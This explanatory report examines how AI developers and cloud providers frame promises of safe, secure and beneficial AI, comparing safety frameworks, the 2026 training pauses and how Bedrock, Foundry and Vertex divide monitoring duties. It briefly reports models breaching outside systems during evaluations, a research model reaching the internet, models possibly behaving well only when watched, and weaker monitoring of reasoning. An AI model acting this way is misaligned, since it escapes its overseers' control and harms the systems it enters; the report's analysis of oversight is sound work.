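# How AI companies and cloud providers promise safe, secure and beneficial AI, and whether the promises can be checked

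## The companies, their roles and the origin of the wording

Companies that build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually describe their work as "responsible", roughly meaning that the systems do no harm, that nobody can steal or tamper with them, and that society is better off for having them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all made such promises, the earliest in 2015. Most are still voluntary, meaning that no law requires them and breaking them carries no penalty in itself, though some laws now partly overlap with them.

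Amazon's version from July 2023 is typical. Just after it and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, Amazon promised to "continue promoting the safe, secure, and transparent development" of AI "that benefits society". An outsider would struggle to show that Amazon had broken this promise, because it names no specific act to check for. Amazon followed it with eight commitments that were more specific, such as testing models by simulated attack and investing in the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

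### Developers and cloud providers

In the same statement, Amazon described itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI. Each role gives a company control over different things.

A developer trains AI models. It chooses the data, runs the training on large numbers of chips, tests the result and decides whether to release it and under what restrictions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are developers. A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing power. The three largest also sell access to models through their own services, which are Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. A bank that wants to use Claude can send its requests to a copy running in Amazon's data centres and pay Amazon for it. A model that customers use this way is called a hosted model, whoever trained it.

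Only the developer can change how a model is trained. The cloud provider can protect the machines and close a customer's account, and the customer decides what job to give the model. A promise of "safe AI" from a cloud provider may therefore cover much less than the same words from a developer, unless the company states which role it means.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both AI companies and cloud providers. Google trains the Gemini models and Amazon the Nova models, while Microsoft, according to Windows Central, is working on its own models alongside those it gets from OpenAI. *Responsible Development of AI*, a Google policy paper from 2018, says that many of the company's toughest internal debates had been about what users might do with its AI tools. In its principles of the same year, Google said that before making a technology available it would consider, among other things, whether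 it was supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating a tool for a customer or building something to order. This implies that Google's responsibility grows with its involvement, which is reasonable enough. But it also implies that Google would bear less responsibility for general-purpose tools, which are what a cloud business mostly sells.

### Commercial ties in late 2026

The roles would be easier to keep apart if the companies were strangers to one another. They are not.

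Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The two companies have since ended that exclusivity in stages. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received 27% of the new company and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Under the current terms, dated 27 April 2026, OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure in most circumstances, but OpenAI may sell all of them through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until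 2030, up to a cap. Citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with other cloud providers before the April amendment, namely Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the news site Index.vn.

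Two cloud providers, Amazon and Google, own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, used the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing of 19 November 2026 to put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the listing price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them, but it may convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special share.

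Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner, that customers could get Claude on all three big clouds, and that more than 100,000 customers were running it on Bedrock. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud providers keep a fee on each sale.

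Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it could not fully foresee or manage the resulting conflicts. Its concern was commercial, that a cloud provider might give its own models, or those of another company it has invested in, priority access to scarce chips. But the same arrangement complicates promises about safety. If Amazon stopped hosting Claude because of a serious fault, it would lose fees and lower the value of its stake in Anthropic, but it would also reduce competition for its own Nova models. An outsider would have trouble telling which consideration had decided whether Amazon acted. Amazon and Google also cannot use a shareholder vote to insist on better safety practice at Anthropic, although they have other ways to press for it as suppliers of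 the chips.

### What framing means

Companies in this position have some choice about how to describe what they owe the public, and social scientists call that choice framing. The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced the idea in his book *Frame Analysis* (1974). He argued that people define a situation according to principles that organise both the events and their own involvement in them, and he called those principles frames. ReStore, an archive of teaching material on research methods, describes frames as cognitive structures that guide how people perceive and represent the world. According to ReStore's *Debates in Frame Analysis*, present-day frame analysis has little in common with Goffman's book, partly because early readers found his method too ill-defined to teach.

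*Framing* (Entman, 1993) shifted the focus of the idea from people's thinking to texts, which makes it more useful for reading company statements. The passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* defines framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular definition of a problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy.

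Amazon's July 2023 statement has all four. The problem is the risk from future models more powerful than any yet on the market. The causes are misuse, weak security and unexpected abilities. The moral judgement is that companies that take precautions act responsibly, and the remedy is a list of tests and safeguards that the companies will run themselves. Other questions become less prominent, such as whether anyone should build such models at all or whether a regulator should be able to inspect them.

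Every text is selective, including those of the companies' critics, and a company may still keep a promise it has framed to its own advantage. Framing does show which questions a company has chosen to answer. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines OpenAI's public documents, separating those for a general audience from those for academics. The researchers coded the themes by hand and tracked changes in vocabulary by computer. They found that the documents mostly discussed safety and risk, and lacked the ethical frameworks and vocabulary that academics and campaigners use. This finding covers only OpenAI. Microsoft and Google gave fairness or bias a prominent place in their 2018 principles, so the industry has not always used the same language as OpenAI.

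### How the wording changed, 2015 to 2023

The word "beneficial" came first, and it came from researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it did not define "we". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, the letter was dated 11 January and its early signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The three founders of DeepMind, by then part of Google, signed it, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Elon Musk. They were endorsing a research programme,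 and no company made a promise.

Eleven months later Sutskever and Musk were among the leaders of a new non-profit laboratory, OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. The word now described an organisation's purpose, and OpenAI supported the promise by arguing that, with no shareholders to satisfy, it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The cloud provider AWS was among the first donors. OpenAI has since taken on investors and reworded its mission.

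OpenAI's founding text has changed slightly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the day it was released, including the hope that AI would spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". The edit may only be tidying, but it removes the one place in that sentence where safety limited distribution, and readers can't tell from the company's page that the wording changed.

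In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft adopted the language together when they set up a non-profit forum called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Suleyman (2016) presented it on DeepMind's behalf in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*. The partnership had people as well as wording in common with the open letter, since Mustafa Suleyman, Horvitz, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who launched it together, had all signed the letter. Its stated objective, as the Computing Community Consortium (2016) quoted it from the press release, was to address the opportunities and challenges of AI "to benefit people and society". The competing firms would pursue this through shared research and recommended best practices. Fortune (2016) reported that the partnership did not intend to lobby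 governments and that its five corporate founders (with DeepMind counted under Google) each took a seat on a ten-member board.

Academics were already using "responsible" before it appeared in company principles in 2018. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) used it to mean designing systems to take ethical considerations into account, in accountable and transparent ways. In January 2018 Smith and Shum, writing for Microsoft, introduced the company's book *The Future Computed* by asking how to ensure that AI is "designed and used responsibly". They answered with six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. The book also has a chapter on the "responsible use of AI". Google published seven principles that June, after more than 4,000 employees had, according to Digital Trends, signed a letter against Project Maven, a military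 contract for analysing drone footage. Google's first principle was "Be socially beneficial", and its third was about safety.

The change from "beneficial" to "responsible" altered what a company was promising. "Responsible" describes how the company behaves, rather than its effects on the world, which it can only partly control and which may take years to show. Behaviour should be easier to check, because one can ask whether a review took place and what it decided. Google's 2018 policy paper described procedures, including a check of every new product against the principles and a council for hard cases, but these were all internal, so outsiders had to rely on Google's account of the results. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) reports that more than 20 firms had published documents of this sort by 2019, and describes such principles as often vague and open to many interpretations.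 It treats "responsible AI", "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" as roughly interchangeable terms.

"Safe, secure" became the headline in July 2023, and this time a government supplied the words. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* credited the Biden administration with drafting the commitments and named safety, security and trust as their guiding principles. Safety and security were already in Microsoft's and Google's 2018 lists, but they now ranked higher, and security now expressly covered model weights.

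Companies kept using the older vocabulary and mixed the terms freely. Amazon's first statement on the commitments uses "safe, secure, and transparent" near the top and "safe, responsible, and trustworthy" further down. A week later, writing about AWS, Amazon called the same commitments "safe, responsible, and effective". Its explanations of responsible development also differ. The first statement includes security and safety among the factors Amazon considers when it builds models, while the later one omits both and adds intellectual property. Amazon doesn't claim that either list is complete, but anyone hoping to hold it to the word "responsible" would first have to ask which list applied.

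### Five kinds of document

The adjectives are a weak guide to what a company has bound itself to do, and the kind of document they appear in is a better one.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | How exact it is | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company | Broad aims, such as "be socially beneficial" | Criticism, sometimes protest by staff |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | Names actions, but seldom amounts or deadlines | No penalty of its own; damage to reputation |
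| Safety framework | The developer | States which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The developer answers to itself, unless a law requires it to comply |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Detailed requirements or methods | Loss of a certificate or contract, where one depends on the standard |
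| Law | A legislature, with detail from regulators | Binding duties, though courts may have to interpret them | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

Google and Microsoft both use the word "standard" for rules they wrote themselves. Google said in 2018 that its AI principles were "concrete standards", but it judged its own compliance and could amend them at any time. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal rulebook that no standards body issued, though Microsoft encourages other organisations to adopt it.

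## What companies mean by "safe"

Company documents use "safe" in three senses. In the first, a safe product does not hurt the person using it, for example by encouraging a distressed teenager to self-harm. In the second, a safe model cannot help anyone cause mass harm, such as by building a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety rulebook, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the third sense, a safe model does what its developers intend and lets people correct or stop it. Researchers call this alignment.

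A company can succeed at one kind of safety and fail at another. A chatbot that treats teenagers with care may still give a competent chemist the missing step for making a nerve agent. A model that always obeyed its user would be well aligned with that user, but its obedience would also make it very useful to a terrorist.

The documents seldom signal a change from one sense of "safety" to another. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) uses the heading "Safety" for both the safety and security of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and the protection of young people. The company's news page also puts its *Safety* label on both new protections for teenagers and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Both uses are reasonable, but someone who hears that OpenAI has strengthened "safety" can't tell from the word alone whether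 the improvement concerns a child's conversation or a model's ability to attack a bank.

Sometimes the meaning of "safe" changes within one argument. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) opens with the mass harm a new model could do by carrying out cyberattacks, then turns to alignment. The shift is justified, because a model that can break into computers is more dangerous if it also tends to act without permission. But it makes the promise harder to check. OpenAI wrote that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, without saying how much would be enough. Companies have been more exact about dangerous abilities, mostly in their safety frameworks.

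### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and other companies published theirs after pledging to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks mostly address mass harm, and recent versions cover alignment at greater length. Companies usually address harm to individual users in other policies.

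The company begins by naming a threat, such as a cyberattack on critical systems. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add stronger protections. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level as one that can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

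Next the company tests the model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when experts tested OpenAI's Astra in 2026, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. If the results cross a threshold, the company adds protections. It may screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, limit who gets access, watch the model's actions, or guard the model weights more closely.

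At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders then reviews whether the protections are good enough and makes a recommendation, such as approving release or asking for more testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Finally, the company publishes an account of the tests and protections, usually with some details removed. The same organisation therefore picks the threat, sets the threshold, designs the test, marks it and rules on the result. The exercise still has some value because the company has written down beforehand what would count as dangerous, but how strictly the framework is applied depends on the people running it.

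### Six frameworks compared

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework all date from February 2025. OpenAI's framework took its current form in April 2025, and Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The most recent is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares these versions, but companies revise their frameworks often.

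| Company and version | Thresholds | When the company must hold back | Who decides | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | No release at High without adequate safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
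| Anthropic, version 3 series, 2026 | A map from abilities to protections, offered as advice for the whole industry | Delay depends largely on whether Anthropic thinks it has a clear lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves changes, and Anthropic keeps a public log |
| Google, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels", including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | No general release until reviewers accept a written case for the protections | Internal governance bodies | Google revises it |
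| Meta, February 2025 | High and Critical, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | No release at High; development stops at Critical | Senior leadership | Meta revises it |
| Amazon, February 2025 | One level each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | No deployment above a threshold without safeguards | Senior leadership | Amazon revises it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low to critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | Development and deployment pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Executive officers or their delegates | Microsoft revises it, with review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer |

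The companies list similar threats but promise different responses. Meta and Microsoft specified when they would stop developing a model. Amazon's promise applied to deployment and covered models that Amazon itself develops, so it does not protect a customer using Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud. None of the six requires an outside body to agree before a release.

OpenAI's provision about rivals requires it to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, another firm's carelessness can lower the standard that OpenAI has to meet. A company can also drop a threat from the list altogether. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that, after an April 2025 revision, the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said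 it would handle these through its terms of use and through monitoring. That may be sensible, but it meant that a model's skill at manipulation could no longer hold up a release under the framework.

OpenAI is rewriting the document again. Most of the text dates from 2023, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models are approaching or reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when the company wrote them.

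### One test score, two responses

Suppose a developer's new model, still in training, scores very highly on a cyberattack test. Without human guidance, it finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writes programs to exploit them.

If the developer were OpenAI, the model would have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards during development, even if it never meant to sell the model. It would have to isolate the machines, monitor what the model does with its tools and pause any work that did not meet the new standard.

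Amazon's 2025 framework set a lower threshold, which the same model would also have crossed. The threshold was substantial help for a moderately skilled person in finding new, valuable flaws and automating attacks on them. Amazon would then have had to withhold the model from customers until it had safeguards in place, but it could have kept training and testing the model internally because the rule applied to deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them among the abilities that needed further investigation.

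Events in the summer of 2026 showed that it matters whether safeguards apply before a model's release. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, Axios reported. A rule that took effect only at release would have come too late in both cases.

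### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's framework once had the plainest stopping rule in the industry. As late as May 2025, the company described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Each level of ability required a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic had defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones for later.

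Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) replaced that structure. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding scheme that matches protections to abilities is part of the industry recommendations. An appendix on competitors makes delay depend largely on whether Anthropic believes it is well ahead of them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces hard requirements with goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding and promises to grade itself on in public.

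Some of the new duties go further than the old ones. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the threats its models pose, the protections in place and the gap between those protections and its advice to the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no passages blacked out and publish their view. None of Anthropic's models required such a review when the policy came out, although the company was already running trials.

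Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so a model could come near a threshold and no one could tell whether it had crossed it. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some protections at the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security that can stop the most able state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

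These are serious reasons. A promise that a company cannot keep protects nobody, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest than breaking it quietly. But a stopping rule matters most when competitors are close and stopping is expensive, and the new version lets Anthropic continue in those conditions. Anthropic's own account also gives some support to the old design. The company says the earlier policy pushed staff to build better defences against chemical and biological misuse, because it required them before launch. Staff could have less incentive to meet goals that the company may miss without consequence.

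Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top" in which its good practices spread to rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that to lead this race, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that this spurs others to do the same. If the practices at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks, spreading them does too little good to justify spurring on that race. The strength of his objection depends on whether rivals would have slowed down if Anthropic had stood aside, and there is little evidence that they would have.

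Anthropic's new policy will give outsiders much more published material to judge, but fewer acts would clearly breach it. Under the old policy, for example, they could ask whether Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without the required protections.

### The argument from passed tests

The ambiguity that troubled Anthropic affects every framework, because they all rely on some version of the argument that a model is safe to release because it passed the company's tests. That argument depends on several premises, any of which could be false.

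Calling a model safe because it passed a company's tests assumes that the tests cover the dangers that matter. A company tests for the threats on its list, and the list reflects what people worried about when they wrote it. OpenAI removed manipulation from its list in 2025, so a model could pass every remaining test and still be very good at manipulating people.

The argument also assumes that tests reveal what the model can and will do. Testers may miss an ability because they gave the model poor tools or too little time. Alignment is even harder to test because a model might behave well only when it appears to be watched. One check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but InfoQ reports that OpenAI's own documentation for Astra described a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model this way.

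It is also hard to tell from a test score how dangerous a model is. Anthropic says its models now do so well on quick biology tests that it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the scores do not show that the risk is high, because answering questions about pathogens is different from making one in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. The thresholds can also be loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and worries that a model could greatly help human hackers before it "automates" anything.

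If a model crosses a threshold, the company must assume that its protections will hold. According to the same commentary, the kinds of protection against misuse that OpenAI lists are reasonable, but it is "very unclear" how much assurance would be enough. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests can still fail against a determined attacker who can try many times.

Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. After release, customers connect a model to new tools, find better ways to prompt it and run it for longer than the testers did. A company can keep monitoring a model on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary, but it cannot recall model weights that it has published.

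Testing is still useful. Defenders of the argument can fairly say that no industry proves its products safe beyond doubt, and a company that tests and then watches what happens will do better than one that does neither. Tests are also much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Astra proved it could attack real software by building working attacks, but a failure to build them would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic reasonably allowed for this by applying the stronger protections when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

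OpenAI has started to ask for more than passed tests. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft. A safety case does at least require a developer to write down the premises of its argument, so that others can challenge them.

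### The pauses of 2026

Frameworks would mean little if companies never gave up anything because of them. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

OpenAI first halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, immediately after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in Astra and slowed work on the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that did not yet meet the new security standard. The company spoke of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

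On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it later released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another stop from 20 September to 1 October, when the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

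In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

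OpenAI acted after security failures, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend, although it told reporters that the measures were more than a reaction to the breach. Its August decisions also followed from its framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. This is about the best evidence there is that a threshold written years earlier can change what a company does. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, and he presented it as a voluntary choice of a higher standard. That is better evidence of good intentions than OpenAI's decisions, but it is less reassuring about future conduct because a company can abandon a voluntary choice as freely as it made it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even to its disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders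 cannot easily see.

Anthropic's six-week delay made very little difference to the pace of AI, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Lifland's median estimates are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

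Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model for a separate calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both results come from the same model of how AI progress speeds up further progress, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

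Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. The delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead but barely change when dangerous systems arrive, since its rivals keep working. Postponement was not the only aim. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days. Outsiders will need evidence about the security work to know whether that happened.

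## What "secure" covers and how developers, cloud providers and customers divide the work

Anthropic wanted six weeks to improve its security, mainly the protection of its model weights. AI companies also use "secure" to describe their efforts to stop customers from using a model to attack or defraud someone, and to keep AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) out of systems that nobody gave them access to. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still rent the model to a criminal or lose control of an agent during a test.

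Stolen weights are dangerous because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't withdraw it. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. One defence, which Anthropic said in 2025 it was using, is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them under this limit takes a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

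Cloud providers have long shared the work of protecting customers' data with the customers themselves, an arrangement called "shared responsibility". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, looks after the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer looks after its own passwords, settings and applications. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Providers*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that the provider should lead the response to a breach of its platform, and the customer should lead if the breach is in an application the customer built on that platform. If the customer rents only basic infrastructure, the two should work together to find where the problem began. A hosted model adds a third party, the developer, whose product may itself be the source of the problem.

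### One request on Amazon's service

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to look for security flaws in the bank's payment software. The bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The request is legitimate, but a thief who had stolen the software could send an identical one.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the model runs inside AWS. AWS's *Data protection* describes a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region. Amazon's Bedrock team runs these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. Amazon therefore has to guard the running copy of Claude's weights, and Anthropic depends on how well Amazon does so.

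Bedrock first checks the bank's settings. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can choose to have AWS store nothing, but Bedrock then refuses requests to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. To use these models, the bank must let AWS keep its prompts and Claude's answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff read them. If the engineer used the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, AWS would not retain the exchange, whatever setting the bank had chosen. The exception is material that appears to show child sexual abuse, which AWS may store, review and report to the authorities.

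Several filters then apply. In a guide for public-sector customers, AWS distinguishes the refusals each developer trains into its model from the protections AWS adds to the platform. The trained refusals vary between model families and even between versions of one model, so the bank's engineer might get help from one version of Claude and a refusal from the next. AWS also advises customers to add their own checks on the model's inputs and to watch for changes in how people use their applications.

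AWS looks for abuse after Claude has answered. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated checks on all stored Fable traffic, with possible human review of exchanges flagged by a classifier. The retention rules allow AWS to review any request to these models, flagged or not. For OpenAI's models, except those with public weights, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't reply.

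### The same request on Microsoft's and Google's services

Moving to the same model on another cloud may change who can read a bank's prompts. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure under Anthropic's data terms, and Microsoft provided access and billing. Anthropic therefore handled the prompts itself, which it did not do on Bedrock.

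Microsoft treated OpenAI's models differently, running them in its own data centres. Its documentation in 2025 promised that OpenAI could not see customers' prompts. Microsoft filtered requests and answers, and could store suspicious exchanges for up to 30 days for authorised employees to review. Some customers could switch off the storage and human review with Microsoft's approval.

Google hosts both its own Gemini models and Claude on Vertex AI. In 2025 its terms let it log prompts for investigation if an automated check flagged suspicious activity. Anthropic advised companies using Claude there to keep their own logs for at least 30 days, and assured them that doing so would not give Anthropic or Google access to the contents. A customer such as a bank therefore had to look for misuse by its own staff. Google is both developer and cloud provider for Gemini, so hiding prompts from the developer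 would mean hiding them from another part of Google. Amazon's Nova models on Bedrock have the same problem.

The table compares what each provider has published. The Microsoft and Google terms predate Claude Fable 5, whose stricter conditions took effect for Amazon's customers in June 2026.

| Duty | Amazon Bedrock, autumn 2026 | Microsoft Foundry, late 2025 | Google Vertex AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
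| Runs the model and holds that copy of the weights | AWS | Microsoft for OpenAI's models, Anthropic for Claude | Google |
| May read stored prompts | AWS staff, for models that require review | Microsoft staff for OpenAI's models; Anthropic's terms govern Claude | Google staff, after an automated flag |
| Filters requests and answers | Developer through training, AWS on the platform, customer if it adds checks | Developer through training, Microsoft for OpenAI's models, customer if it adds checks | Developer through training, Google on the platform, customer if it adds checks |
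| Looks for abuse | AWS | Microsoft for OpenAI's models, Anthropic for Claude | Google, and the customer through its own logs |
| Can cut off the customer's cloud service | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
| Answers for the application and its users | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Each provider holds customers responsible for their own applications. This is fair when a customer, such as a bank, decides who may use the model and for what, but less fair when the fault lies in the model, because the customer can't inspect the weights or retrain them.

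### How a usage policy reaches the customer

A developer's usage policy sets out what people may not do with its models, such as writing malicious software. Anthropic may have no direct dealings with a bank that buys Claude from Amazon, so the bank's purchase contract has to require it to follow the policy.

Customers on Bedrock must follow the usage policy of the developer whose model they use, which they can find through the model's licence terms, as well as Amazon's policies on acceptable use and responsible AI. AWS enforces both sets of rules, and the bank has to pass them on to its employees and anyone else who uses its application. If the bank switches from Claude to a model from the French developer Mistral, Mistral's usage policy replaces Anthropic's, and Amazon's policies still apply.

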